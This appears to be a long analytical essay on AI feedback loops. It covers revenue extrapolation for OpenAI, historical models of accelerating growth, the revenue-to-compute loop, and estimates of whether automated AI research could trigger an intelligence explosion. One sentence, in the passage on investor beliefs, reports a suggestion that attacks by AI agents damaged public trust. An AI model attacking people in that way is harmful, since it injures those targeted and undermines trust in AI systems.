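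Simple extrapolation predicted OpenAI's revenue surprisingly well for a while. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) fitted a growth rate of 3.2-fold a year to OpenAI's run rate, which had reached $13 billion that August. Extending that trend gives about $50 billion for the end of September 2026, almost exactly what OpenAI told investors. Growth was less steady than the trend, since Wheatley's report of 77% growth during the third quarter implies a run rate of only about $28 billion at the end of June. Still, for 14 months, extending the trend would have beaten any forecast based on how fast companies of that size usually grow.

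Then growth stopped, at least for a time. In October OpenAI was telling investors to expect a run rate of $70 billion or more by the end of the year, according to unnamed sources cited in Sky News Arabia's *أوبن إيه آي تستهدف 70 مليار دولار إيرادات سنوية بنهاية 2026* (2026). But the run rate was still $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below OpenAI's internal target for the quarter, according to sources for a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. Extending the earlier trend with a ruler would have given about $61 billion. The Journal's sources blamed much of the stall on a weak reception for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI's spokesperson did not give a total, but said that the run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing quickly.

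Two flat months are weak evidence about the next two years, particularly when a single product launch may explain them. But growth had already shown hints of slowing. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) added the two companies' run rates together and found that the total rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. The total nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took about four months to double again, though the paper warned that the dates and figures were too uncertain to take literally.

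You and Bye offered two explanations for the surge in AI revenue. Revenue may keep growing at an extraordinary rate because each improvement in the models opens up new kinds of work. Alternatively, coding agents, which write and test software on their own, may have become good enough around the end of 2025 to set off a burst of sales that will fade. They pointed out that OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's launch, and then only threefold in 2024.

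OpenAI's latest forecast leaves little room for growth to slow. If its revenue run rate is still $50 billion at the start of 2027 and then grows at a constant percentage rate, it would have to rise by 43%, to about $71 billion by December, to bring in the roughly $60 billion for the year that the original plan implied. To bring in the $105 billion the company now reportedly expects, the run rate would have to nearly quadruple, to about $190 billion.

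## Accelerating growth in human history

In his 2008 post against hockey-stick plans, Hanson allowed one large exception, the human economy. He wrote that it has tended to grow faster as it got bigger, and that its history is the strongest evidence for growth that accelerates for more than a short while. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas a thousand years ago a doubling took centuries.

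The usual explanation is a feedback loop between people and ideas. More people have more ideas, and an idea can spread to everyone without its inventor losing it, so a larger population improves its technology faster. Better technology, such as a higher-yielding crop, feeds more people. Suppose doubling the population doubles the percentage rate at which technology improves, and population always rises to the number of people that technology can feed. The population's percentage growth rate is then proportional to its size. This is the power law with a returns exponent of 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

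### Friday, 13 November 2026

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a curve of this kind to world population. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as in the logistic equation. Von Foerster's group argued that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with nature. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and arrived at

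N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was only about 7%. Each doubling takes about half of the time left before 2026.87, so N reaches infinity on that date, which is Friday, 13 November 2026.

TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. But his group did trust the trend behind the projection. They argued that because technology had kept pace with population for over a hundred generations, it would keep pace for at least three more.

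### Five regions without contact

Kremer (1993), in *Population growth and technological change*, turned the loop into an economic model and extended the data back to one million BC. He found that population's growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to its size until recent decades. By itself, this is weak evidence for the loop, since anything else that grew throughout history would also have risen with population.

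His second test avoids this problem. Around 12,000 years ago, at the end of the last Ice Age, rising seas cut several populated regions off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. In Kremer's description of the world in 1500, quoted in Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, and then by mainland Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and bone needles. *More people, more ideas* adds that the larger regions also had more people per square kilometre, as we would expect if better technology let them feed more people.

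Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. Eurasia, for example, had many more large animals that people could tame. The test also supports only the idea that more people produce more ideas. It doesn't show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps.

### Roodman's simulated histories

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) applied the idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. He estimated that the growth rate rises with output to the power of about 0.55, which makes the returns exponent 1.55. In his model, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. After the 19-year doubling that ended in 2019, the next would take 13 years and the one after that 9, and infinitely many doublings would be complete by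 about 2060.

Real history includes plagues and collapsing empires, so Roodman added random shocks that carry forward into later growth. He simulated 10,000 histories, and actual history mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. Projecting from 2019, he gets a median date of 2047 for infinite output, give or take 16 years. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* notes that the model gives a 50% chance of annual growth reaching 30% by 2043. Under the model, the chance that growth never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, but that figure assumes the model has the right structure.

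Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given date and comparing its predictions with what happened next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions from earlier data, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th. Every figure since 1990 has been unusually low compared with the predictions. Growth therefore sped up more abruptly in the 19th century than the model predicted, and has since been slower than predicted.

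He also showed that standard growth theory produces explosions once technology depends on investment. In a simple example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each stock rises by 4, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. The economist Robert Solow's influential models from the 1950s avoid this explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the society is.

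Roodman does not expect infinite output, because new technology takes time to spread. When he added natural resources that growth uses up to his model, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He interprets the infinite values in his model as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could spike or plunge, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion in growth.

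### Hanson's separate eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) interprets the same history as a few long periods of steady growth. In a 2000 revision, he fitted three exponentials to world output since two million BC.

| Era | Doubling time of output | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
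| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

The figure for the industrial era is the pace that growth approaches as a slow transition finishes. When Hanson wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years. A similar model with four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best simple curve that goes to infinity. But it had many more adjustable numbers, which would improve the fit even if distinct eras of growth never existed.

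Hanson then estimated that if another jump resembled the earlier ones, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At two weeks, it would grow about 67-million-fold in a year. To estimate when the jump would come, he assumed that the present era would last for as many doublings of output as an earlier one. The four-exponential model gave dates that included 2032 and 2066, while both dates from his preferred three-exponential model had already passed. He concluded only that a jump might come within a century. Even that is a loose guess, because it is based on only two or three past jumps.

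The two readings imply different warning signs. If acceleration is smooth, growth in the whole economy should rise for decades before it becomes extreme, but if it comes in jumps, total growth could look ordinary until shortly before the change. Hanson suggests looking instead for a small part of the economy that is already growing at the new pace. A sector that doubles every year and makes up 1% of output adds only about one percentage point to growth, but within four years it could add more than ten.

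Both models have since predicted faster growth than occurred. Hanson's preferred version implies that output should have doubled about every 13 years between 2000 and 2019, but doubling took 19 years.

### What the ancient data can support

The two readings differ most about the ten thousand years before 1700, where the evidence is worst. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* (2020) traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas supplied most of Kremer's figures, joked that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

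Other datasets provide little independent support. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that the economic historian Angus Maddison also relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500. Estimates of ancient output have the same weakness. Most people lived near subsistence, so researchers mostly multiply population by a fixed income. Roodman's starting figure, for example, is 4 million people times $400.

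Garfinkel also tested whether the population figures, taken at face value, show acceleration. He assumed a growth rate proportional to P^b, where P is population, so that b = 0 means steady exponential growth and b = 1 is Kremer's result. Using data up to 1700, he found a range for b of about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes Kremer's value but doesn't rule out steady growth or a milder acceleration. Roodman objected in the comments on Garfinkel's post that rejecting b = 1 doesn't settle much, because any b above 0 leads to a singularity, and Garfinkel agreed.

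Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered a simpler argument for early acceleration in the same discussion. Suppose population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. If it had grown at that rate since 10,000 BC, it would have multiplied about 13,000 times before AD 1, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But he conceded that this argument depends on the population figure for AD 1. An error of a factor of two in that figure could remove most of the evidence, because if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold rise over the earlier period, which is much more plausible.

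Garfinkel thinks a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the data at least as well as a long, smooth acceleration. Farming societies got their energy from crops and muscle, few people could read, and organised research hardly existed. Christiano replied that so many differences between farming and industrial societies make a sudden jump harder to explain, unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel answered that they did change within a few centuries, whatever the reason, and that economic historians often describe one change as setting off the next.

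Garfinkel is more convincing about the data, but the same weakness undermines Hanson's doubling time for the farming era, which comes from much the same figures. Growth clearly rose a great deal around the Industrial Revolution, which shows that a century of steady growth need not continue. But that rise doesn't show when growth will accelerate again, or even that it will, since a transition from farming to industry can happen only once.

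### The link from income to births

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) dates the start of the slowdown to about 1963. Under von Foerster's equation, the growth rate would have kept rising, to 3% by 1994 and 10% by 2017. For the start of 2020, the equation gave a population of about 27 billion, but the world had fewer than 8 billion people.

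The total population took decades to fall behind the curve because growth in 1968 was faster than the 1.7% that the equation gave for that year, which put the population ahead. Umpleby lists a 1987 item in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming* that population was still ahead in 1994. Anyone who compared growth rates instead of totals could have seen the departure by about 1980.

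The population did not run out of food, so von Foerster's group was right that technology would keep up. But people's response to being richer changed. *Population, Technology, and Growth*, by the economists Oded Galor and David Weil, describes an early phase in which higher incomes lead to faster population growth. As technology advances, education becomes more valuable, and parents eventually have fewer children and invest more in each. After that, ideas still raise incomes, but higher incomes no longer lead to more people who can come up with ideas.

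In this account, the loop raised incomes until people stopped responding to higher incomes by having more children. Forecasters could not have seen this coming from the two thousand years of data that fitted the curve to within about 7%, because for most of that time people had not been rich enough for their response to change. But birth rates in much of Europe had fallen since the late 19th century as incomes rose, although the baby boom made this easy to overlook in 1960. A forecaster who asked whether richer countries were having more children would have had a reason to doubt the curve.

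### Machines in place of births

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, attributes both the long acceleration of growth and its end to the link between output and population. Labour, capital and technology could all grow together while more output led to more people. Once higher output stopped raising births, growth stopped accelerating, and output per person in the leading economies has risen at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. Because ideas get harder to find, even this steady growth has required a growing number of researchers.

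If machines could do the work people do, including research, more output could again pay for more workers. Davidson argues that growth could then exceed 30% a year, which would double world output in under three years. The number of workers might also grow much faster in response to output than it did in the past. A child takes about two decades to become an inventor, but a commenter on *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled* points out that AI systems can copy themselves, and a copy needs only a computer to run on.

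The conventional forecast is much lower. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his essay, Roodman (2026) calls it reasonable to expect world growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less as population levels off and poorer countries finish catching up. He presents his model as a challenge to that view, arguing that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

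Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that the explosive models depend on a "knife edge", because a small change in the returns to capital decides whether growth fades or keeps accelerating. This is a fair warning against precise forecasts. But the economy could be on either side of that threshold, since better technology could push the returns above it and shortages of land or energy could hold them below.

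Much also depends on how completely machines replace people, because any work that still needed people would become a bottleneck.

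## Revenue that pays for better AI

Machines' output can pay for more machines before they replace workers throughout the economy. A smaller version of this loop already operates inside the AI industry. A company sells the use of a model, spends the money on chips, data and staff, and builds a more capable model that brings in more money. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours argues in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that the evidence for this loop is stronger than the evidence for AI that improves its own algorithms. It expects the revenue loop to take five to twenty years to transform the world, while the algorithmic loop might take months.

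### What a more capable model earns

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, reported in August 2026 that the leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic fits this well, with a tenfold rise for every 15.2 points. It was $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, just after OpenAI's o1 model had scored about 143, and $105 billion in August 2026, when the best score was 161.

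But this doesn't show that a 15-point gain causes a tenfold rise in revenue. As the AI Futures Project points out, revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers. Customers also need time to find uses for a new model. You and Bye think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow. And a new model can disappoint, as OpenAI's flat run rate in autumn 2026 showed.

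Recent revenue growth probably came more from existing customers than from new ones. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) cites the payments company Ramp's index of business spending, in which the share of businesses paying for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August, to 56.1%. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% that quarter. Customers may have spent more because the models improved, or because they were getting used to the tools they already had.

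The link between capability and output looks far weaker for the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. If the ECI kept rising by 14 points a year, it would gain 42 points over those three years, and the tenfold-per-15-points pattern would multiply AI revenue by about 630, to $66 trillion. The executives' forecast and this extrapolation can't both be right. An AI company can grow for years by taking money its customers would have spent elsewhere, but this gets harder as the company becomes a noticeable part of the economy.

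### What the money buys

Frontier AI companies increase their computing power three- to fourfold a year, while their revenue has grown four- to fivefold, according to 80,000 Hours. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar estimate for the world's AI chips, whose total computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though public data since 2024 are scarce. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. There are hardly any estimates of what the companies spend on data.

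For the next link, comparisons of models of different sizes show that ten times as much training compute (the computing power used to make a model) adds about 15 ECI points on average. If training compute still grows four- to fivefold a year, that growth accounts for roughly 9 to 10.5 of the 14 points that the best score gains each year. Progress would therefore slow by about two-thirds or more if companies stopped buying more computing power.

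Ten times the computing power adds about 15 points, and 15-point gains have come with ten times the revenue, which at constant prices buys ten times the computing power. A 1% increase in computing power therefore leads to about another 1% increase. This makes the loop's returns exponent about 1, a suspiciously neat result on the line between slowing down and speeding up. But if better models caused only half of the revenue growth (measured in tenfold steps) and the rest came from customers getting used to AI, the exponent is only about 0.5.

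Money spent on chip research could make the loop stronger. Forethought estimates from the long record of Moore's Law that each doubling of hardware research has led to about five doublings of the computing power that a dollar buys. But those gains took decades, and a company that doubles its order for this year's chips gets at most twice as many.

### Adding the loops together

The revenue loop overlaps with the one in which AI improves its own algorithms, because both produce more capable models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when several such loops together accelerate growth. In its model, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth accelerates if these effects together outweigh the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

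Suppose that 1% better software makes software improve 0.6% faster and the stock of chips grow 0.5% faster, and that 1% more chips has the same two effects. Neither loop can raise its own percentage growth rate by itself, because 0.6 and 0.5 are both below 1. But if software gets 6% better and the stock of chips grows by 5%, software improves 6.6% faster and the stock of chips grows 5.5% faster. Each one's speed has risen by a larger percentage than its level, so both percentage growth rates rise.

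In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough, but that is a big assumption.

Cunningham and colleagues give a simplified version of the test:

ab/(1 − s) + y(m + d) + ay(x + n)/(1 − s) > 1.

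Each letter is an elasticity.

| Letter | If this rises by 1% | it changes this by so many per cent |
|---|---|---|
| a | efficiency of algorithms | capability |
| b | capability | speed at which algorithms improve |
| s | efficiency of algorithms | speed at which algorithms improve, directly |
| y | capability | output or revenue |
| m | training compute | capability |
| d | data | capability |
| x | computing power for experiments | speed at which algorithms improve |
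| n | computing power for running AI researchers | speed at which algorithms improve |

The term ab/(1 − s) describes AI that improves its own algorithms. The term y(m + d) describes revenue that buys training compute and data, and the last term describes revenue that pays for research. If the three terms are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, they add up to 1.1 and progress accelerates, even though each is well below 1. If better models earned no extra revenue, y would be zero and only the algorithmic term would remain. The formula assumes that s is below 1, that the y(m + d) loop can't accelerate by itself, and that purchases of compute and data rise in proportion to revenue.

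Calculating the economic terms requires y, m, d, x and n, and only m has a reasonably good estimate. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calibrate only the algorithmic term, which they roughly estimate at about 0.6, and leave the economic terms for future work. The research terms could be large. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments.

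Taken at face value, the revenue figures would make ym about 1 and the total at least 1.6. With a total that high, progress should be speeding up noticeably, but the best ECI score has risen in a straight line for two years. Either the economic loop is too slow to have had a visible effect yet, or much of the revenue growth had causes other than better models. The total would be below 1 only if better models caused less than about 40% of that growth, and nobody has measured their share.

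Researchers who have guessed at the odds are fairly confident that combined loops would accelerate. Forethought put the chance at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software together with chip design, and 90% if robots also build the chip factories. These odds assume that AI does all of the relevant work and that neither regulation nor conflict interferes.

### Investors pay in advance

Most of the money in this loop still comes from investors and lenders rather than customers. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors' expectations finance AI companies' budgets more than current revenue does. In December, unnamed sources said OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, and its revenue forecast implied sales of about $35 billion. If it spent the sum of the two, $80 billion, investors and lenders would cover about 56% of its spending.

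Investors let an AI company build data centres before it has the revenue to pay for them. Suppose a data centre takes two years to build and the company expects its revenue to triple every year. It has to order a building big enough to serve nine times its present sales, which those sales can't pay for. Investors who believe the forecast can pay, and the company gets the computing power it needs to try to meet the forecast. If revenue instead grows by 50% a year, it will be only 2.25 times as high when the building opens, and the building will be four times as big as the company needs.

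This loop is unusual because an AI company can raise money on a forecast and use it to build a better model, whereas a magazine can't spend fees from subscribers it has only predicted. A rising budget is therefore weak evidence that the forecast is right, since the budget may be rising only because investors believe the forecast. Even if the models improve as promised, investors could lose their money if competition pushes prices down.

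If investors stopped covering their 56% of OpenAI's spending, the company would have to cut that spending by more than half, even if every customer stayed and its models were still improving. With less computing power, the next models would improve more slowly, which would seem to confirm the investors' doubts. Investors' beliefs can also change for reasons that have little to do with the models' capability. Technology shares fell in October 2026 after a report of lower revenue at OpenAI, although much of the apparent drop came from a different way of counting sales. Fortune suggests that attacks by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic may have damaged trust among the public and potentially investors.

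### Running out of money

Even patient investors eventually need customers who can pay. If annual AI revenue starts at $100 billion and triples every year, it reaches $8.1 trillion in the fourth year, or about 7% of the roughly $120 trillion the world economy now produces annually at market exchange rates. A fifth tripling would bring it to 20%, and it would pass today's world output after about six and a half years. Revenue isn't the same as output, because companies also buy from one another, so these percentages only indicate scale.

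The pressure would start earlier, in the fourth year, when AI revenue would rise by $5.4 trillion. Growth of 3% would add only $3.6 trillion to world output that year, so even if all of that went to AI companies, customers would still have to cut other spending. A similar calculation appears in work by You and Bye, who call it naive as a forecast but use it to show the alternatives: within about six years, either AI revenue growth slows or AI reshapes the economy. The economist Benjamin Moll told Fortune that AI insiders predict explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own part of the technology industry to everything else. He thinks industry insiders made the same mistake in Germany's gas crisis of 2022.

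A limit on spending would slow progress without stopping it. Suppose AI budgets can grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, while each dollar buys 40% more computing power every year. Computing power would then grow 1.44-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. If each tenfold increase adds 15 ECI points, computing power's contribution to progress would fall from 7.8 points a year to 2.4.

### Chips, power and neighbours

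Construction may limit the loop before money does. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months. Getting a new chip design into factories and printing enough chips takes many months, and building new chip factories takes years. Three companies make nearly all of the special fast memory that AI chips need. A large order can raise the price of chips or memory long before it increases the supply. When that happens, twice the money buys less than twice the computing power.

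Electricity is a similar problem. If computing power grows 3.3-fold a year and chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, power use still grows about 2.4-fold a year. A company that uses one gigawatt today, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need 13 gigawatts in three years.

It would also need sites for the data centres. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years, according to press figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Some of those developers may build elsewhere, so the total may overstate the lost capacity. But moving takes time, and a one-year delay matters a great deal to a company that plans to triple in that year.

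These limits affect how fast growth can be more than how far it can eventually go. Forethought thinks the energy available on Earth could support about 100,000 times as much chip production, far more than the next few years of growth could reach.

### If AI makes the economy bigger

The calculation of when AI revenue would overtake the economy assumes that the economy barely grows. But if more output could pay for more machine workers, as in Davidson's 2021 argument, output might grow much faster, and customers would have more to spend. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the theory and conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that growth could explode even without increasing returns to scale, that is, even if doubling the workers, tools and factories only doubles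 output.

80,000 Hours cites a standard growth model in which a general-purpose robot costing under $10,000 raises economic growth to 30% a year. At that rate, world output would almost triple in four years, and AI revenue of $8.1 trillion would be 2.4% of it. But if AI revenue tripled every year, it would overtake the whole economy after about eight and a half years, only two years later than if the economy didn't grow.

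The reply also depends on robots. 80,000 Hours points out that a chip costing $2 an hour to run could earn $20 an hour or more doing an office worker's job, but only while such workers are scarce. Without robots, it expects the loop to end when everyone has so much digital help that another chip earns less than it costs.

Output can take off even if automation takes a long time to finish. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), data from the economy help machines do their current tasks better and take on new ones. Eventually, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. If the share is proportional to 1/t, for example, it halves between years 10 and 20 but doesn't halve again until year 40. Growth still becomes explosive once the economy can reinvest in more capital, though wages stagnate.

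For AI companies, when the economy grows matters as much as how large it eventually becomes. Output has to rise before their spending reaches the present limit, or investors have to keep paying until output rises. The executives who expect a gain of 0.8% over three years aren't planning for such a rise.

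## AI that speeds up AI research

An AI company can use a better model in its own research as soon as the model is ready, without waiting for customers to pay or factories to open. In 1965 I. J. Good argued that this kind of feedback loop was bound to run away. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he concluded that the machine "could design even better machines" and that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion that left human intelligence far behind (quoted in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad 2024).

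Good's argument shows that the machine can build a better one, but not how long the next improvement will take. Suppose a machine needs a year to design a successor that thinks twice as fast. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much thought, the successor finishes it in nine months, its own successor needs less than seven, and progress keeps accelerating. But if each doubling takes three times as much thought as the last, the successor needs 18 months, the machine after that needs 27, and progress slows. No people are involved in either case, so full automation alone doesn't determine whether progress accelerates.

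Cunningham and colleagues distinguish full automation, when AI can do all of the research as well and as cheaply as people, from self-sustaining acceleration, when the growth rate keeps rising without any increase in outside inputs. A laboratory could accelerate while people still did part of the work, or slow down even when fully automated.

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that growth could accelerate for long enough to matter. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad wants strong evidence for such a curve, because research usually gets harder over time. For example, new drugs approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. This means we shouldn't take Good's conclusion for granted, but it doesn't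 refute him. Better AI would give an AI laboratory a larger or more capable workforce, which a new drug doesn't do for drug research. The outcome depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the research gets harder.

### What one ECI point has to be worth

Cunningham and colleagues turn that comparison into a product of three elasticities. Progress accelerates by itself if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1.

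One estimate of the return to research comes from dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year, so reaching a given capability takes about a third as much training compute as it did a year earlier. Research staff and computing power for experiments have also grown roughly threefold a year, so the return is about 1.

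The last factor comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ten times the training compute adds about 15 points, or 6.5 points for each increase by a factor of e (about 2.7). Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute, so this factor is 6.5. The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point must increase research effort by more than about 15%.

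Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points. With a return of 1, the next doubling comes as quickly only if research effort has doubled in the meantime. The 4.5-point gain therefore has to double research effort, which means raising it by about 15% per point, compounded continuously. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this test, Anthropic's progress would be accelerating by itself if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

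Nobody has measured that response directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough check. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff have since reported getting four times as much done with AI as without it. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is a 9% gain per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The product of the three factors is then about 0.6, which is below the threshold. Reaching it would have taken roughly a twelvefold increase in output.

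Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from a survey, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, that asked 130 research staff to imagine doing the same projects without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Research also needs computing power, so a researcher who works four times as fast doesn't produce four times as much research. And the calculation pairs a survey about one model, Claude Mythos Preview, with the ECI score of another. If the true uplift was twofold, each ECI point added only about 4%.

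The response can also be estimated from spending. Under the assumptions of Cunningham and colleagues, it equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by the value of a better model relative to more copies of the old one. A 2023 estimate of that relative value is 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend more than half of its research budget on running AI to pass the threshold. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think companies still spend little on running AI compared with staff and experiments. The reported 9% would require a share between 29% and 58%, so either the uplift figure is too high or the 2023 estimate is out of date.

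There are also reasons to expect the response to rise. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could therefore understate recent gains. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those points added 19%, which is above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

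The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and estimates differ widely. The table shows the threshold for several of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, keeping the other numbers the same.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | What each ECI point must add to research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
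| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The three lowest estimates cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of general data, while the two highest cover the whole process. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the reported 9% is already enough. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. Their caution seems right. The calculation shows which numbers matter, but its conclusion depends on which published estimate is used, so it is weak evidence.

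Even if the product passed 1, the acceleration might be narrow. The loop requires only the skills that help AI improve algorithms, and many of these can be tested quickly and automatically. AI could improve rapidly at software and mathematics but slowly at running a business or treating patients, for lack of data. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration might still spread to other skills if the narrow system produced a way for models to learn new skills from far fewer examples.

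### The evidence for an explosion

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider a laboratory where AI already does all the research. Doubling the efficiency of its software then gives it twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The key number, which researchers call r, is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. It equals the ratio λ/β from the earlier discussion of the returns exponent, and it passes 1 at the same point as that exponent. If r is above 1, each doubling of total research effort improves the software by more than enough to double the number of AI researchers.

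Ege Erdil and colleagues have also estimated r from the history of software, as have Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) does the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the results.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1–4 |
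| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. Language models are the most relevant field, so this is evidence for an explosion, though it comes from a single estimate.

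In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues worked out how fast such a loop might run. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper isn't an independent check on their view.

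Chan and colleagues first estimate the size of an automated workforce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers, though they allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need no more computing power to run than present models.

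They then average three of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before (2^(1.01−1.40) ≈ 0.76). If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

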